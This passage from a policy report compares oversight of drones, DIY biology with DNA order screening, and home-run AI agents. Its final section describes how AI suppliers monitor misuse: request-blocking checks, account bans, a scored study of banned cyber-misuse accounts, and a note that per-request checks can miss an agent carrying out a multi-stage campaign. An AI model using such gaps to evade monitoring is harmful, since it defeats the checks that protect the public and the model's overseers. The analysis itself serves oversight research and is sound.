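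Manufacturers had to comply with the Remote ID rule from September 2022 and operators from September 2023, though the FAA held off enforcement until March 2024. By April 2025, 50% of commercial registrations and 31% of recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment, according to ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025). Some of the other owners had probably stopped flying, and others may have flown only at approved sites where drones don't need Remote ID. Even so, these shares are low for a year after enforcement began. A hobbyist whose drone weighs 0.55 pounds or less needs neither registration nor Remote ID.

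The FAA originally wanted drones to send the same information over the internet as well, so that authorities could follow flights from anywhere. It dropped that requirement after public objections and technical difficulties. Drones now only have to broadcast the information, so a receiver must be nearby to pick it up. In ASSURE's study, two-thirds of the signals came from within a mile of the receiver. Remote identification is useful only if somebody can read the signal and respond, and the same would be true of proposed identifiers for AI agents.

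GAO's *Drones* (2024) found that local, state and tribal police knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. An officer who wanted a drone owner's name had to ask one of 25 FAA agents, who covered the whole country and also helped with drug-smuggling cases. The agents typically replied within 48 hours, while ASSURE found that drone flights typically last less than 35 minutes. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked said the delay would seriously hamper their response. GAO had picked the seven partly from FAA committees, so they weren't a representative sample, but a typical force was probably no better informed.

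An officer doesn't always need a name to stop a flight. In 2025, more than 92% of drone operations were within half a nautical mile (about 900 metres) of the pilot, according to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*. With built-in Remote ID, an officer who knew how to read the signal could often walk over and ask the pilot to land. The lack of training was therefore a bigger problem than the slow database, and should have been much cheaper to fix.

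By January 2026 the FAA had built an interface that lets authorised users look up drone registrations. The Department of Homeland Security has an agreement to use it, but the Justice Department chose not to take part. In March the FAA showed police officers at a conference how to use an application that displays the registration details of nearby drones. GAO then marked its recommendation on helping the police as implemented, but one conference presentation is weak evidence that ordinary patrol officers can use the system. Homeland Security had expected to finish its own application by the end of August 2025, but GAO still lists the related recommendation as open. A recommendation on sharing drones' locations over a network is also open, pending a new FAA rule.

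### How often people break the rules

Small drones must generally stay below 400 feet. Near many airports, operators also need permission, which they can usually get within moments through an automated system. The FAA divides the airspace around these airports into squares. For each square, it sets the highest altitude it will approve without further safety analysis.

The Embry-Riddle researchers tested compliance near Daytona Beach International Airport in Florida in 2019. For 30 days in August and September, with a break for Hurricane Dorian, they recorded drone flights with a receiver that detected only drones made by DJI, a Chinese manufacturer. Only 19 of the 271 flights (7%) matched one of the system's approvals for that place and time. About a third (34.3%) were too high, with 32 above 500 feet, including three above 1,500 feet.

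The 7% probably overstates how many people ignored the rules. Some operators may have had permission by another route, as universities and public agencies often do, and hobbyists had gained access to the automated system only that July. But a missing approval can't explain a drone at 1,500 feet, and at least some of those operators must have known their drones were very high.

ASSURE's 2025 study used the newer Remote ID signals. Between November 2023 and November 2024, seven receivers at four places in Indiana and one in Florida recorded 6,037 flights with usable altitudes. Embry-Riddle, which led the work, reports how many went above the general limit:

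| Highest altitude | Flights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Below 400 feet | 4,683 | 77.6% |
| 400 to 500 feet | 573 | 9.5% |
| 500 feet or higher | 781 | 12.9% |

Some of these operators may have had permission to fly higher. The altitudes are also inexact, because Remote ID rules allow an error of up to 150 feet and the researchers had to assume that each drone took off from ground level. With that 150-foot error, a drone recorded at 450 feet may have been flying legally at 390. The 781 flights at 500 feet or higher are more worrying than the 573 just below 500 feet, because crewed aircraft routinely fly at 500 feet and above. The researchers thought most of these higher flights were recreational, judging by the types of drone.

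The sample could be better or worse than the country as a whole, because ASSURE chose the sites partly for convenience and most were in one state. Drones without Remote ID didn't appear, so the study missed anyone who had neglected to fit it.

In the Daytona study, 12% of flights went above 500 feet, and in the later study 13% reached at least that height. The knowledge test and Remote ID were both introduced between the two studies, so the similar figures are mildly discouraging. But the studies covered different places and used different receivers, so the comparison can't show that the new rules had no effect.

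The 2025 annual report of ASSURE's follow-on project found that 5.3% of operations took place above 500 feet. The report appears to count individual position signals, while the earlier study counted whole flights, so the two figures don't show that high flights fell by more than half. If a ten-minute flight spent one minute above 500 feet, the earlier study would count the whole flight as high, but the new report would count only a tenth of its signals as high. Drones in the earlier study spent about 10% of their flying time in airspace that crewed aircraft typically use. Comparing that figure with the 5.3% is closer to like-for-like and suggests a fall, although the sites again differed.

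The same report found that 58% of operations were above the altitude limits on the FAA's airport maps. According to DroneXL (2026), this figure covers only operations in mapped areas. Those made up 39% of the total, so about 23% of all operations were above a mapped limit. Operators can get permission to exceed a mapped limit after further analysis, and the receivers can't tell which operators had permission. ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic* describes the findings as preliminary and mentions problems with data quality.

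These altitude figures may understate the risk to helicopters. Nearly 30% of the positions in the follow-on data were closer to a heliport than to an airport, and drones generally flew nearer to heliports. Many aviation charts and drone-planning apps leave heliports out. An operator who checks the map can therefore fly next to a hospital landing pad without knowing it is there, and the map's publisher could prevent that more easily than the operator could.

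### DJI's built-in limits

DJI made more than 96% of the drones that ASSURE's follow-on project detected. Until January 2025, the company built flight limits, known as geofencing, into the drones it sold in the United States, although no American law required it to. The software compared the drone's position with a stored map and prevented it from taking off in or flying into the most sensitive areas, such as those around major airports. In some less sensitive areas, owners could unlock the drone by confirming that they had permission.

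Geofencing suits careless users because it works even if they have never heard of the rule. Calandrillo and colleagues wanted much more of it because they thought manufacturers could keep drones out of restricted areas far better than the FAA could. A determined attacker could modify the software or build a drone without it, but most hobbyists would use the drone as sold.

On 13 January 2025, DJI announced that it would replace its American no-fly zones with warnings that operators could dismiss. It noted that the law makes the operator responsible and argued that Remote ID had made detection and enforcement much easier. That was optimistic, since GAO had found seven months earlier that many police forces didn't know how to use Remote ID. ASSURE warned that the change could bring more drones into protected airspace, and Warwick's *Study Highlights Drone Remote ID Limitations* connects the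 concern to DJI's dominance of the market. Because of that dominance, one company's decision could remove a safeguard for nearly every drone owner in the country.

Four days before the announcement, a drone had hit a firefighting plane near Los Angeles. Peter Akemann had launched the drone from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at damage from the Palisades fire. He flew it at least 2,500 metres towards the fire, where the FAA had banned drones, and lost sight of it. The collision made a hole about three inches by six in the wing of the plane, a Super Scooper, which drops water on fires. The crew landed safely, but the plane was out of service for several days while the fires were still burning.

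DJI's old limits were still in force, so their removal didn't cause the collision. The limits didn't prevent it either, perhaps because a stored map can easily miss a temporary ban. The drone was apparently one of DJI's Mini models, which weigh just under 250 grams. If so, a hobbyist could have flown it without registration or Remote ID. The rule against flying out of sight did apply to Akemann, and he could have avoided the collision by following it.

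The Daytona study suggests that geofencing did not prevent flights above the FAA's mapped limits, although DroneXL writes that it "used to prevent exactly these kinds of incursions". Every drone the study detected was a DJI model from the years when geofencing was in place, and a third of them still flew too high. Geofencing may have been much better at keeping drones away from runways, which was its main purpose. ASSURE could check this by using the same receivers to compare how many drones entered the former no-fly zones before and after January 2025. No such comparison seems to exist yet.

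### Punishing careless flyers afterwards

Ravich argues that the government should start with fewer rules, broadly allow commercial drones, and deal with careless, reckless or malicious operators case by case afterwards. He had been general counsel to a drone company, so he knew the burdens of regulation first-hand but also had reason to emphasise them. Congress told the FAA to integrate drones into American airspace by September 2015, but general rules for commercial flights didn't arrive until 2016. In the meantime, Ravich writes, conscientious businesses waited while unscrupulous ones flew anyway and took the profits.

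This is a real burden, and a prior rule imposes it on careful people as well as careless ones. Calandrillo and colleagues make a similar complaint about the rule that operators must keep their drones in sight, which they would abolish because it blocks uses such as delivering medical supplies. But the collisions near New York and Los Angeles both involved drones that hobbyists had flown out of sight, so the rule addresses a real danger. The FAA grants waivers to operators who can show how they will detect other aircraft. It had approved over 1,000 by December 2025, according to GAO. Waivers seem better than abolishing the rule, although applying for one takes time and money that a small firm may not have.

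Punishment after the event works only if someone can find the person responsible. The FAA can impose fines of up to $75,000 per violation, but in August 2024 it announced that it had proposed fines against only 27 people over about 21 months. The seven receivers in ASSURE's study recorded about 27 flights at 400 feet or higher in an average week. Some of those flights were legal, but the chance of a fine for any one illegal flight was tiny.

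Individual penalties can still be severe. Dorenkamp (2026) reports in *Ag drone boom brings increased oversight and potentially costly fines* that an agricultural drone company in the Pacific Northwest faces a federal fine of nearly $290,000. This account comes from the head of a drone manufacturer, who was warning farmers about the cost of regulation.

Police can find far more offenders when they know where to look. During the 2026 World Cup, they seized more than 500 drones in about three weeks, according to Scripps News' *Drone crackdown* (2026). *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) reports that one of the people charged, a 26-year-old Texan, flew too close to an event while allegedly trying to film a church in Houston. If that account is right, he was careless rather than malicious. Few police forces could sustain this effort outside major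 events.

Even when investigators find the person responsible, money may not undo the harm. Akemann pleaded guilty within weeks and agreed to do 150 hours of community service and pay for the repairs, which cost at least $65,000, but he couldn't make up for the days the firefighters had lost. If a drone destroyed an airliner, no hobbyist could pay to replace it. Careless people often don't expect to cause harm, so they may not think about penalties when they take off.

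The argument for punishing only after harm is strongest for small accidents with an identifiable culprit, such as a drone breaking a neighbour's window, and much weaker for rare accidents that do great damage. It also depends on rules made beforehand, because the police would need registration and Remote ID to find most offenders who don't leave a wrecked drone behind.

### What keeps the harm small

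If roughly a fifth of flights go above 400 feet and collisions are still very rare, compliance can't fully explain the safety record. Most of the sky is empty most of the time, and most drones are light. A drone's collision energy is half its mass times the square of its closing speed with the aircraft. At 70 metres per second (about 157 miles per hour), that is about 610 joules for a 249-gram drone, 3,300 for a three-pound drone and 61,000 for a 55-pound one. Among drones of the 22 models that ASSURE's follow-on project detected most often, almost 94% weighed three pounds or less.

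Nearly half of the position data came from hovering drones, and only 0.1% from drones moving faster than 50 miles per hour. About 45% of operations took place where the population data showed nobody living or working. A slow drone does less damage if it hits a person, but the drone's speed makes little difference in a collision with a fast plane, and pilots find a hovering drone harder to spot.

Regulation is partly responsible for the low weights. Hobbyists don't have to register drones that weigh 0.55 pounds or less, and DJI's Mini models weigh 249 grams, one gram under the usual metric version of that limit, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The registration rule probably did more good by encouraging lighter drones than by collecting names, even though the lightest drones are now the hardest to trace. The 400-foot limit has probably helped too, since more than three-quarters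 of flights in ASSURE's study stayed below it. But most hobbyists have little reason to fly higher, so nobody knows how many of those flights would have stayed below 400 feet anyway.

Small drones and a mostly empty sky probably explain more of the safety record than registration, the knowledge test or Remote ID. There is no good evidence that any of those three has reduced accidents. Even a very light drone can put an aircraft out of action, as happened when one made a hole in the Super Scooper.

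Heavier drones are becoming more common. The FAA registered 4,753 drones of more than 55 pounds in 2025, 70% more than the year before, and 8,637 were active at the end of the year. Their operators need individual exemptions or certificates, a much stricter requirement than hobbyists face. A collision with one of these drones could easily destroy a small plane, so the good safety record of light drones is little reason to relax the rules for heavy ones.

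## Do-it-yourself biology: community norms and screening of DNA orders

Drone owners have a good safety record largely because their machines are light and the sky is mostly empty. Amateur biologists also have a good record, although some of them alter living things that can multiply. They are part of the do-it-yourself (DIY) biology movement and experiment in garages, kitchens and shared community laboratories.

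### The movement and its size

DIY biology began in the early 2000s in American cities such as Boston, San Francisco and New York. Its practitioners grow glowing plants, build biological sensors and sequence genes. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman, 2023) describes some more ambitious projects. The Open Insulin Project, which started in a community laboratory in Oakland in 2015, aims to sell insulin for $7 a vial instead of the usual $175 to $300. A dog breeder is trying to correct the mutation that gives Dalmatians bladder stones, using CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at a chosen point. CRISPR has made gene editing much cheaper, and a beginner can buy a kit for about $200.

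Nobody knows how many people do do-it-yourself biology. The DIYbio online group has over 5,100 members (Eireiner, 2025, *Extra-institutional science*), but people can join without ever doing an experiment. That figure also leaves out people who buy a kit and never join a group. Mehlman and colleagues cite a forecast that the market for amateur gene-editing supplies would pass $52 million by 2027. If a tenth of that were spent on $200 kits, it would buy 26,000 of them, though schools might buy many.

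Community laboratories are easier to count, and some have closed. Eireiner (2025), in *Make your own laboratory*, interviewed 23 DIY biologists in Britain, Germany and Canada between 2020 and 2022. One said the British "craze" peaked around 2016 and 2017. By 2022 only two community laboratories in the United Kingdom, in London and Cambridge, had the registration required for genetic modification. Groups in Manchester, Nottingham and Montreal had closed their laboratories or apparently stopped work. Members called other groups "zombie spaces", which looked active online but didn't answer messages, so a count based on websites would be too high.

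The best-known survey of do-it-yourself biologists is in *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013), published by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. The survey covered 359 people, according to SynBioBeta's *Friendly, Open, Innovative*. VICE's *For the Most Part, DIY Biologists Are Not Working on Creating Pandemics* reported that only 8% worked exclusively at home. Most used a shared or university laboratory, and about 62% had studied biology at college or university.

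In a newer survey that Eireiner ran in 2021, 76% of the 152 respondents had or were studying for a degree in the natural sciences, and 56% worked or had worked in academia. The typical member of the organised movement is therefore better trained than the typical drone owner. The surveys provide much less evidence about people using kits alone at home. Eireiner recruited respondents through social media, email lists and meet-up groups, which probably reached few people who work alone.

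### What has gone wrong

The clearest safety failure began with a manufacturer. In March 2017 German authorities reported harmful bacteria in a $150 DIY CRISPR kit from the United States that was supposed to contain a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Tests on two kits, ordered about four months apart, found several other kinds of bacteria, including some that resist antibiotics, according to CIDRAP's *ECDC says risk from contaminated CRISPR kits low* (2017).

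The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) then rated the kit's risk of infection as low for healthy users (*Risk related to the use of 'do-it-yourself' CRISPR-associated gene engineering kit*, 2017). Germany restricted imports of the kit. Makery's *Germany launches a legal battle against the DIYbio CRISPR-Cas9 kit* (2017) reports that the kit's maker, Josiah Zayner, protested to the Bavarian authorities and, after they confirmed their decision, published an open letter defending his company.

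Two kits are too few to show how many were contaminated. The buyers could hardly have prevented the problem, because a beginner has no easy way to identify the bacteria in a tube. As with the factory passwords that Mirai exploited, the manufacturer was much better placed to protect everyone who used the product.

Later in 2017 Zayner injected himself with CRISPR-edited DNA on a livestream. He hoped to switch off a gene that limits muscle growth, but it didn't work. In 2018 another biohacker, as some amateur biologists call themselves, injected himself with a home-made herpes treatment in front of an online audience. These men risked their own health, but later experiments could involve other people. At a conference in 2019, Zayner suggested that experimenters who treat patients might consider working in countries with less government oversight.

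There appear to be no documented cases of DIY biology seriously harming a third party. This is only partly reassuring, because nobody collects accident reports from home experimenters and some of them keep their work secret. If a contaminated kit infected a user's elderly neighbour, a doctor would probably treat the infection without hearing about the kit.

Even a complete record would leave a lot of uncertainty. If 5,000 people had experimented for 15 years without seriously harming a stranger, those 75,000 person-years would give 95% confidence that each person's chance of such an accident was below 1 in 25,000 a year. At that upper limit, 5,000 people would still cause one about every five years. Severity matters too. Mehlman and colleagues worry about gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population much faster than normal inheritance would. One mistaken release could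 spread on its own, as Thomas Austin's rabbits did.

### Codes, committees and the FBI

DIY biologists in Europe and North America drafted codes of ethics in 2011. The codes ask members to be open about their work, to work safely and to use biology only for peaceful purposes, but they have no force over people who never read them. In January 2013 the DIYbio network launched a website where amateurs could put questions to biosafety officers. This helped careful amateurs who didn't know what precautions to take.

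Shared laboratories can go further because they control who can use them. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) describes the rules at BioCurious, a community laboratory in Silicon Valley. Everyone who works with biological materials there must take a safety course, whatever their education. Anyone who wants to use an organism that isn't on the approved list must ask a safety committee, which can accept, change or reject the plan.

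This arrangement is good because somebody other than the enthusiast decides whether the experiment is safe, before any harm occurs. But it doesn't reach people who work only at home, and home laboratories may be quite common in some places. Eireiner found that Canadian DIY biologists talked openly about having them, while some in Britain and Germany avoided the subject.

In 2004 and 2008, FBI agents raided amateurs' basement laboratories because they suspected that the owners had dangerous chemicals. From 2009 the FBI instead sent observers to meetings and laboratories. It also organised annual conferences with safety training and sponsored iGEM, an international student competition in genetic engineering. Some community laboratories now tell FBI agents about their experiments.

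Canada's public health agency took a similar approach. It brought DIY biologists together in 2016 and 2020 and left them largely to regulate themselves. The Canadians whom Eireiner interviewed strongly praised the agency, partly because it hadn't added any rules. One argued that amateurs need other members' help to succeed, so the community can see what they are doing. A few, though, worried about visitors who knew little about biosafety.

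Good relations make people more likely to report a worrying experiment, and raids would probably have driven people into hiding. But nobody seems to have studied whether the codes, committees or outreach prevented any accidents. Most of the evidence comes from members of the movement, who have reason to present it as responsible. Mehlman and colleagues still prefer self-governance to heavy regulation, and propose an ethical duty to report rogue experiments. Publishing a summary of such reports would help fill the gap in the safety record.

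### Warnings, labels and licences

In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that selling gene therapies for people to use on themselves, or kits for making them, was illegal without its approval. The warning gave sellers a clear reason to stop advertising such products, but the FDA has little power over somebody who mixes a treatment at home and sells nothing. Inspectors might need a warrant to enter the house, and the agency couldn't afford to check thousands of small laboratories. Mehlman and colleagues found that, by early 2023, the FDA hadn't taken enforcement action against any individual DIY biologist.

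California's legislature responded to Zayner's injection by unanimously passing a labelling law in 2019. Anyone who sells a gene therapy kit must warn on the package that the kit is not for self-administration. *MIT Technology Review*, quoted by Mehlman and colleagues, reported that no product on sale met the law's definition of such a kit. The law therefore probably changed nothing at first. Even if a kit had carried the warning, it wouldn't have stopped Zayner, who knew what he was injecting.

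Some European countries license the work itself. A 1990 German law allows genetic engineering only in licensed laboratories, and violators can be fined up to €50,000 or imprisoned for up to three years, according to Kolodziejczyk and Malone (2018). A licence requirement can't make people more careful if they don't know about it, and DIY biologists were still surprised when the authorities repeated this one in early 2017.

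Britain also requires a registered site for genetic modification, which rules out most home laboratories. One organiser told Eireiner that this made the barriers to entry "very, very, very high", though rents and a shortage of volunteers also kept the number of laboratories down. Licensing probably reduces risk by limiting how much genetic work amateurs do, but it also means that they learn and invent less.

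Comparing countries gives little evidence of how much licensing helps. Canada tolerates home laboratories and Germany largely forbids genetic engineering in them, yet neither country has a documented case of serious harm to outsiders from a home laboratory. This could mean that licensing made little difference, or that such accidents are too rare to show up in either country.

### Screening at the supplier

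DNA suppliers can help protect the public without finding or persuading every amateur. Biologists who need specific DNA usually order it from a company that makes it to specification. The supplier can compare the ordered sequence with a list of sequences of concern from dangerous organisms or toxins. It can also check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. If either check raises a concern, the supplier can investigate and refuse to send the order.

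Suppliers need to check both the sequence and the customer, because the same sequence may be suitable for a vaccine laboratory but not for a hobbyist's kitchen. Under US health department guidance, described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, suppliers should verify the recipients of sequences of concern and record each transfer. Custom DNA is a scarce input, as access to a strong model is for AI agents, so a few suppliers can stop a dangerous project even if the person behind it has never read a code of ethics.

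DNA synthesis companies began screening orders voluntarily. In 2002 researchers made poliovirus chemically, which showed that synthetic DNA could be misused. By the mid-2000s, private organisations had developed screening software for suppliers, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

Screening software can work well. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four programs that their makers had recently strengthened. Two reliably detected dangerous sequences without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, still thinks developers urgently need additional methods because AI keeps changing the threat.

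Testing screening software doesn't show how many suppliers use it or what they do when it flags an order. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, has set two targets for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). These targets suggest that suppliers have not yet reached those levels.

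Incomplete screening coverage matters less with careless customers than with malicious ones, because a terrorist has a reason to look for a supplier that skips the checks, while a careless hobbyist will probably order from any convenient company. Still, screening wouldn't have prevented any of the known incidents. The problem with the contaminated kits was unwanted bacteria, not a dangerous DNA order, and a sequence that affects muscle growth is no threat to the public. Screening is meant to prevent a much worse accident or attack than any that DIY biologists are known to have caused.

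### The rules in late 2026

In April 2024 the White House published OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which followed from President Biden's executive order on AI. Researchers with federal life-sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the framework. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records.

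The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The table draws on NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to use approved suppliers | Recipients of federal life-science funding | The same group |
| How suppliers qualify | Mainly by declaring that they comply | By using screening services that a federal standards agency has verified, and by checking customers |
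| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Suppliers and screening services report them |
| Benchtop machines | Rules on their sale | New machines must also refuse jobs that a verified service hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |

Suppliers must also keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

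*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move to verified screening real progress but doubted whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has to verify the screening services, would get enough money to do it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines but does not require it.

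The policy's largest gap for DIY biology is that it doesn't cover people or companies without federal research money, which presumably includes most home experimenters and community laboratories. Many of their orders may be screened anyway, because a supplier that serves universities could find it easier to screen everyone. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening when its competitors don't. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to require every supplier to screen orders.

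Both chambers of Congress have bipartisan bills on screening DNA orders, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, which will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them. In June 2026, leaders of DNA manufacturers joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in asking for a law that requires screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers' support makes commercial sense, since a general rule would stop less careful competitors from saving money by skipping the checks.

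The British government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, as the American advocacy group ARI (2026) noted in January, but the European Parliament and the member states must agree to it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to keep their American customers.

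### Did norms and screening work, or was the work too hard?

The record may be good because codes, safety committees and screening kept amateurs away from dangerous experiments, or because amateurs couldn't have done those experiments anyway. If difficulty was the main protection, the record could get worse as biology becomes easier, even if everyone keeps the same norms.

There is good evidence that laboratory work is hard for beginners. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* reports that amateurs struggle even with rudimentary experiments, because much of the skill is tacit, learned by practice and not from written instructions. British organisers told Eireiner that universities teach this skill through something like an apprenticeship, which volunteers can't easily reproduce. One Canadian member admitted that the movement had "not too much to show for it".

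Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though, because many members of the movement have scientific training. George Church, a Harvard geneticist quoted by Mehlman and colleagues, estimated that a skilled person could edit a human embryo's genes in a community laboratory for under $2,000. Yet there seems to be no known case of this in a community laboratory. Trained members may hold back because of professional norms, because they have careers to lose, or because they prefer other projects, such as making insulin.

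Kits also make some tasks easy. A journalist with almost no experience in genetics used one of Zayner's kits to make bacteria resistant to an antibiotic in a weekend. But the manufacturer had chosen the experiment, supplied the materials and written the instructions, and bacteria with the same resistance were already common in American meat. Her success doesn't show that a beginner could design and carry out something dangerous.

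People who reject the movement's norms provide a rough test of what happens without them. Zayner ignored the caution that many DIY biologists urge, and his attempt to change his own muscles failed. Home experimenters have no safety committee, yet they have caused no known disaster. Screening was voluntary for most of the period, and Mehlman and colleagues report that some experimenters got around suppliers' sales restrictions. This suggests that the difficulty of the work and a lack of interest in dangerous experiments protected the public more than norms or screening did. But the evidence is thin, because the people least bound by the norms are also the least likely to report an accident.

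Better records could help settle the question. Safety committees could publish how many proposals they rejected or changed, and why. If the committees stopped many experiments that the applicants could have finished, norms probably mattered. Suppliers could publish the same information about orders from individuals and community laboratories. If they almost never had to refuse one, screening can't have been the main reason for the good record, although it may have deterred some people from ordering. American suppliers covered by the policy must keep records for eight years, and these could provide some of the figures, but there may be no such records for suppliers outside it.

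Researchers could also measure difficulty directly by having beginners do harmless laboratory tasks and repeating the trial as kits and AI tutors improve. If beginners became much more capable and accidents stayed rare among people with no committee or screened supplier, neither difficulty nor the formal safeguards would explain well why accidents are rare. If accidents rose mainly among those people, the safeguards would look much more valuable than they do now.

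## What model suppliers and hosts can stop

Someone who runs an AI agent at home depends on outside companies, much as an amateur biologist depends on a supplier that screens DNA orders. These companies provide the model, sometimes a rented machine, and the payment, email or social media services through which the agent reaches strangers. Each can stop some accidents, but each sees a different part of what the agent does.

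### What each service can see and do

| Service | What it can see | What it can do | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The agent's instructions, memory and results of earlier actions | Refuse a request, close the account, change the model | Before the agent acts, if an automatic check catches the request |
| Hosting company | Who pays, how much traffic leaves the machine, complaints from victims | Disconnect the machine or switch it off | Within minutes, once somebody decides to |
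| Bank or payment company | Payer, recipient, amount and time | Hold, refuse or sometimes reverse a payment | Seconds for a hold, days or weeks for a reversal |
| Email, code or social platform | What the agent's account sends or posts | Limit the number of messages, remove a post, suspend the account | At once for automatic limits, hours or days after a complaint |

The sports club's treasurer, for example, has an agent that emails every member a list of who owes what. The model supplier receives both the instruction to chase unpaid fees and the draft that names the debtors, so an automatic check could detect that the agent is about to send personal details to a whole mailing list. The email provider sees the messages go out but not the instruction. If the agent runs on a rented machine, the hosting company sees only some encrypted traffic.

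The model supplier therefore has the best chance of preventing this accident. But banks and platforms can see an agent's action whatever model it uses, and can act even if the supplier does nothing. Stein argues that governments should monitor the tools agents use as well as what models write. He tried this with Britain's financial authorities by tracking public tools that let agents make financial transactions. Most tools that change something support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but those for financial transactions are growing quickly. Because the method counts downloads, a regulator can use it to see that agents are starting to move money, but not to stop a payment. A bank can stop one by holding an unusual transfer until the customer confirms it.

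### Changing the model and watching its use

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests and to ask for clarification before acting on a vague instruction. This training protects even people who never open the settings page. It reaches every user at once, unless the supplier keeps selling the old version and some deployers stay with it.

Monitoring can catch some of what training misses. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) report that Anthropic's most capable models now have automatic checks that can block a single request, such as one for help with ransomware. Some requests could come from either an attacker or a defender, so Anthropic runs a verification programme that lets security professionals continue such work.

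Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each from 0 to 100 based on the user's intent and skill, how far the model could help, and the actual or possible damage. The share with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the 832 don't represent all the accounts Anthropic banned.

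The users' technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28, which means it explains about 8% of the variation in a simple linear model. The number of techniques a user tried was also a poor guide. A spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 received the maximum score of 100, although dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many techniques. It scored higher because its agent carried out one stage after another with little human help. A supplier that judges each request separately could easily miss such a sequence, so Anthropic is developing ways to detect it.

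Careless use is harder to detect than deliberate misuse because the deployer's intentions are good and the requests are ordinary. False alarms are also a serious problem when accidents are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in a thousand of a supplier's million deployers is about to cause an accident, and that a monitor flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It will flag 900 people correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so only about 8% of its alarms will be right. Closing all those accounts would be absurd, but asking each deployer to confirm the agent's next action would take them only a few seconds, so suppliers should usually respond to alarms about careless use that way.

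### Eleven million banned accounts

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. The table's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from its reports of February 2025 (Anthropic (2025)), August 2025 (Anthropic (2025)) and January 2026 (Anthropic (2026)). The latest figures come from its July 2026 report, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported them in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案*.

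| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but misuse may not have risen as much. One person can open thousands of accounts, and Claude probably had many more users in 2026. The grounds for a ban may have widened too. In August 2025 Anthropic described these bans as a response to breaches of its usage policy. By January 2026 it also listed breaches of its terms of service and its rules on which countries people may use Claude from.

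The totals don't separate these reasons, so they can't show how many careless deployers lost access, if any did. They also don't show how long the accounts had been active before the ban, which matters because a ban prevents only later harm. Anthropic's more detailed reports concentrate on deliberate misuse. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven areas include hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse, but none would cover an agent that deletes the wrong files.

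The rise in successful appeals suggests that Anthropic made more mistakes in 2026, though its reviewers may also have become more lenient. Its own appeal decisions imply that it had wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts. If the bans that weren't appealed were wrong as often as those that were, the number would be about 1.2 million. The true figure is probably well below that, because people who open accounts for fraud have little reason to appeal.

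### Checking who the customer is

A banned user can often open another account, so suppliers have a reason to check identities. An anonymous user posted a copy of Anthropic's help text on Diffchecker, titled *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, which explains how the company does this. An outside firm, Persona, collects the customer's identity document and a selfie and keeps them on its own systems. Anthropic doesn't store copies of the images but can look at the records when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal. Persona may use the data only to verify identities and improve its fraud prevention.

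Identity checks make bans harder to escape and could help investigators find whoever is responsible for an agent. Like drone registration, though, they don't teach people to be careful, so they do little to prevent careless accidents directly. The club treasurer would willingly show his passport, and his agent would still send the same email.

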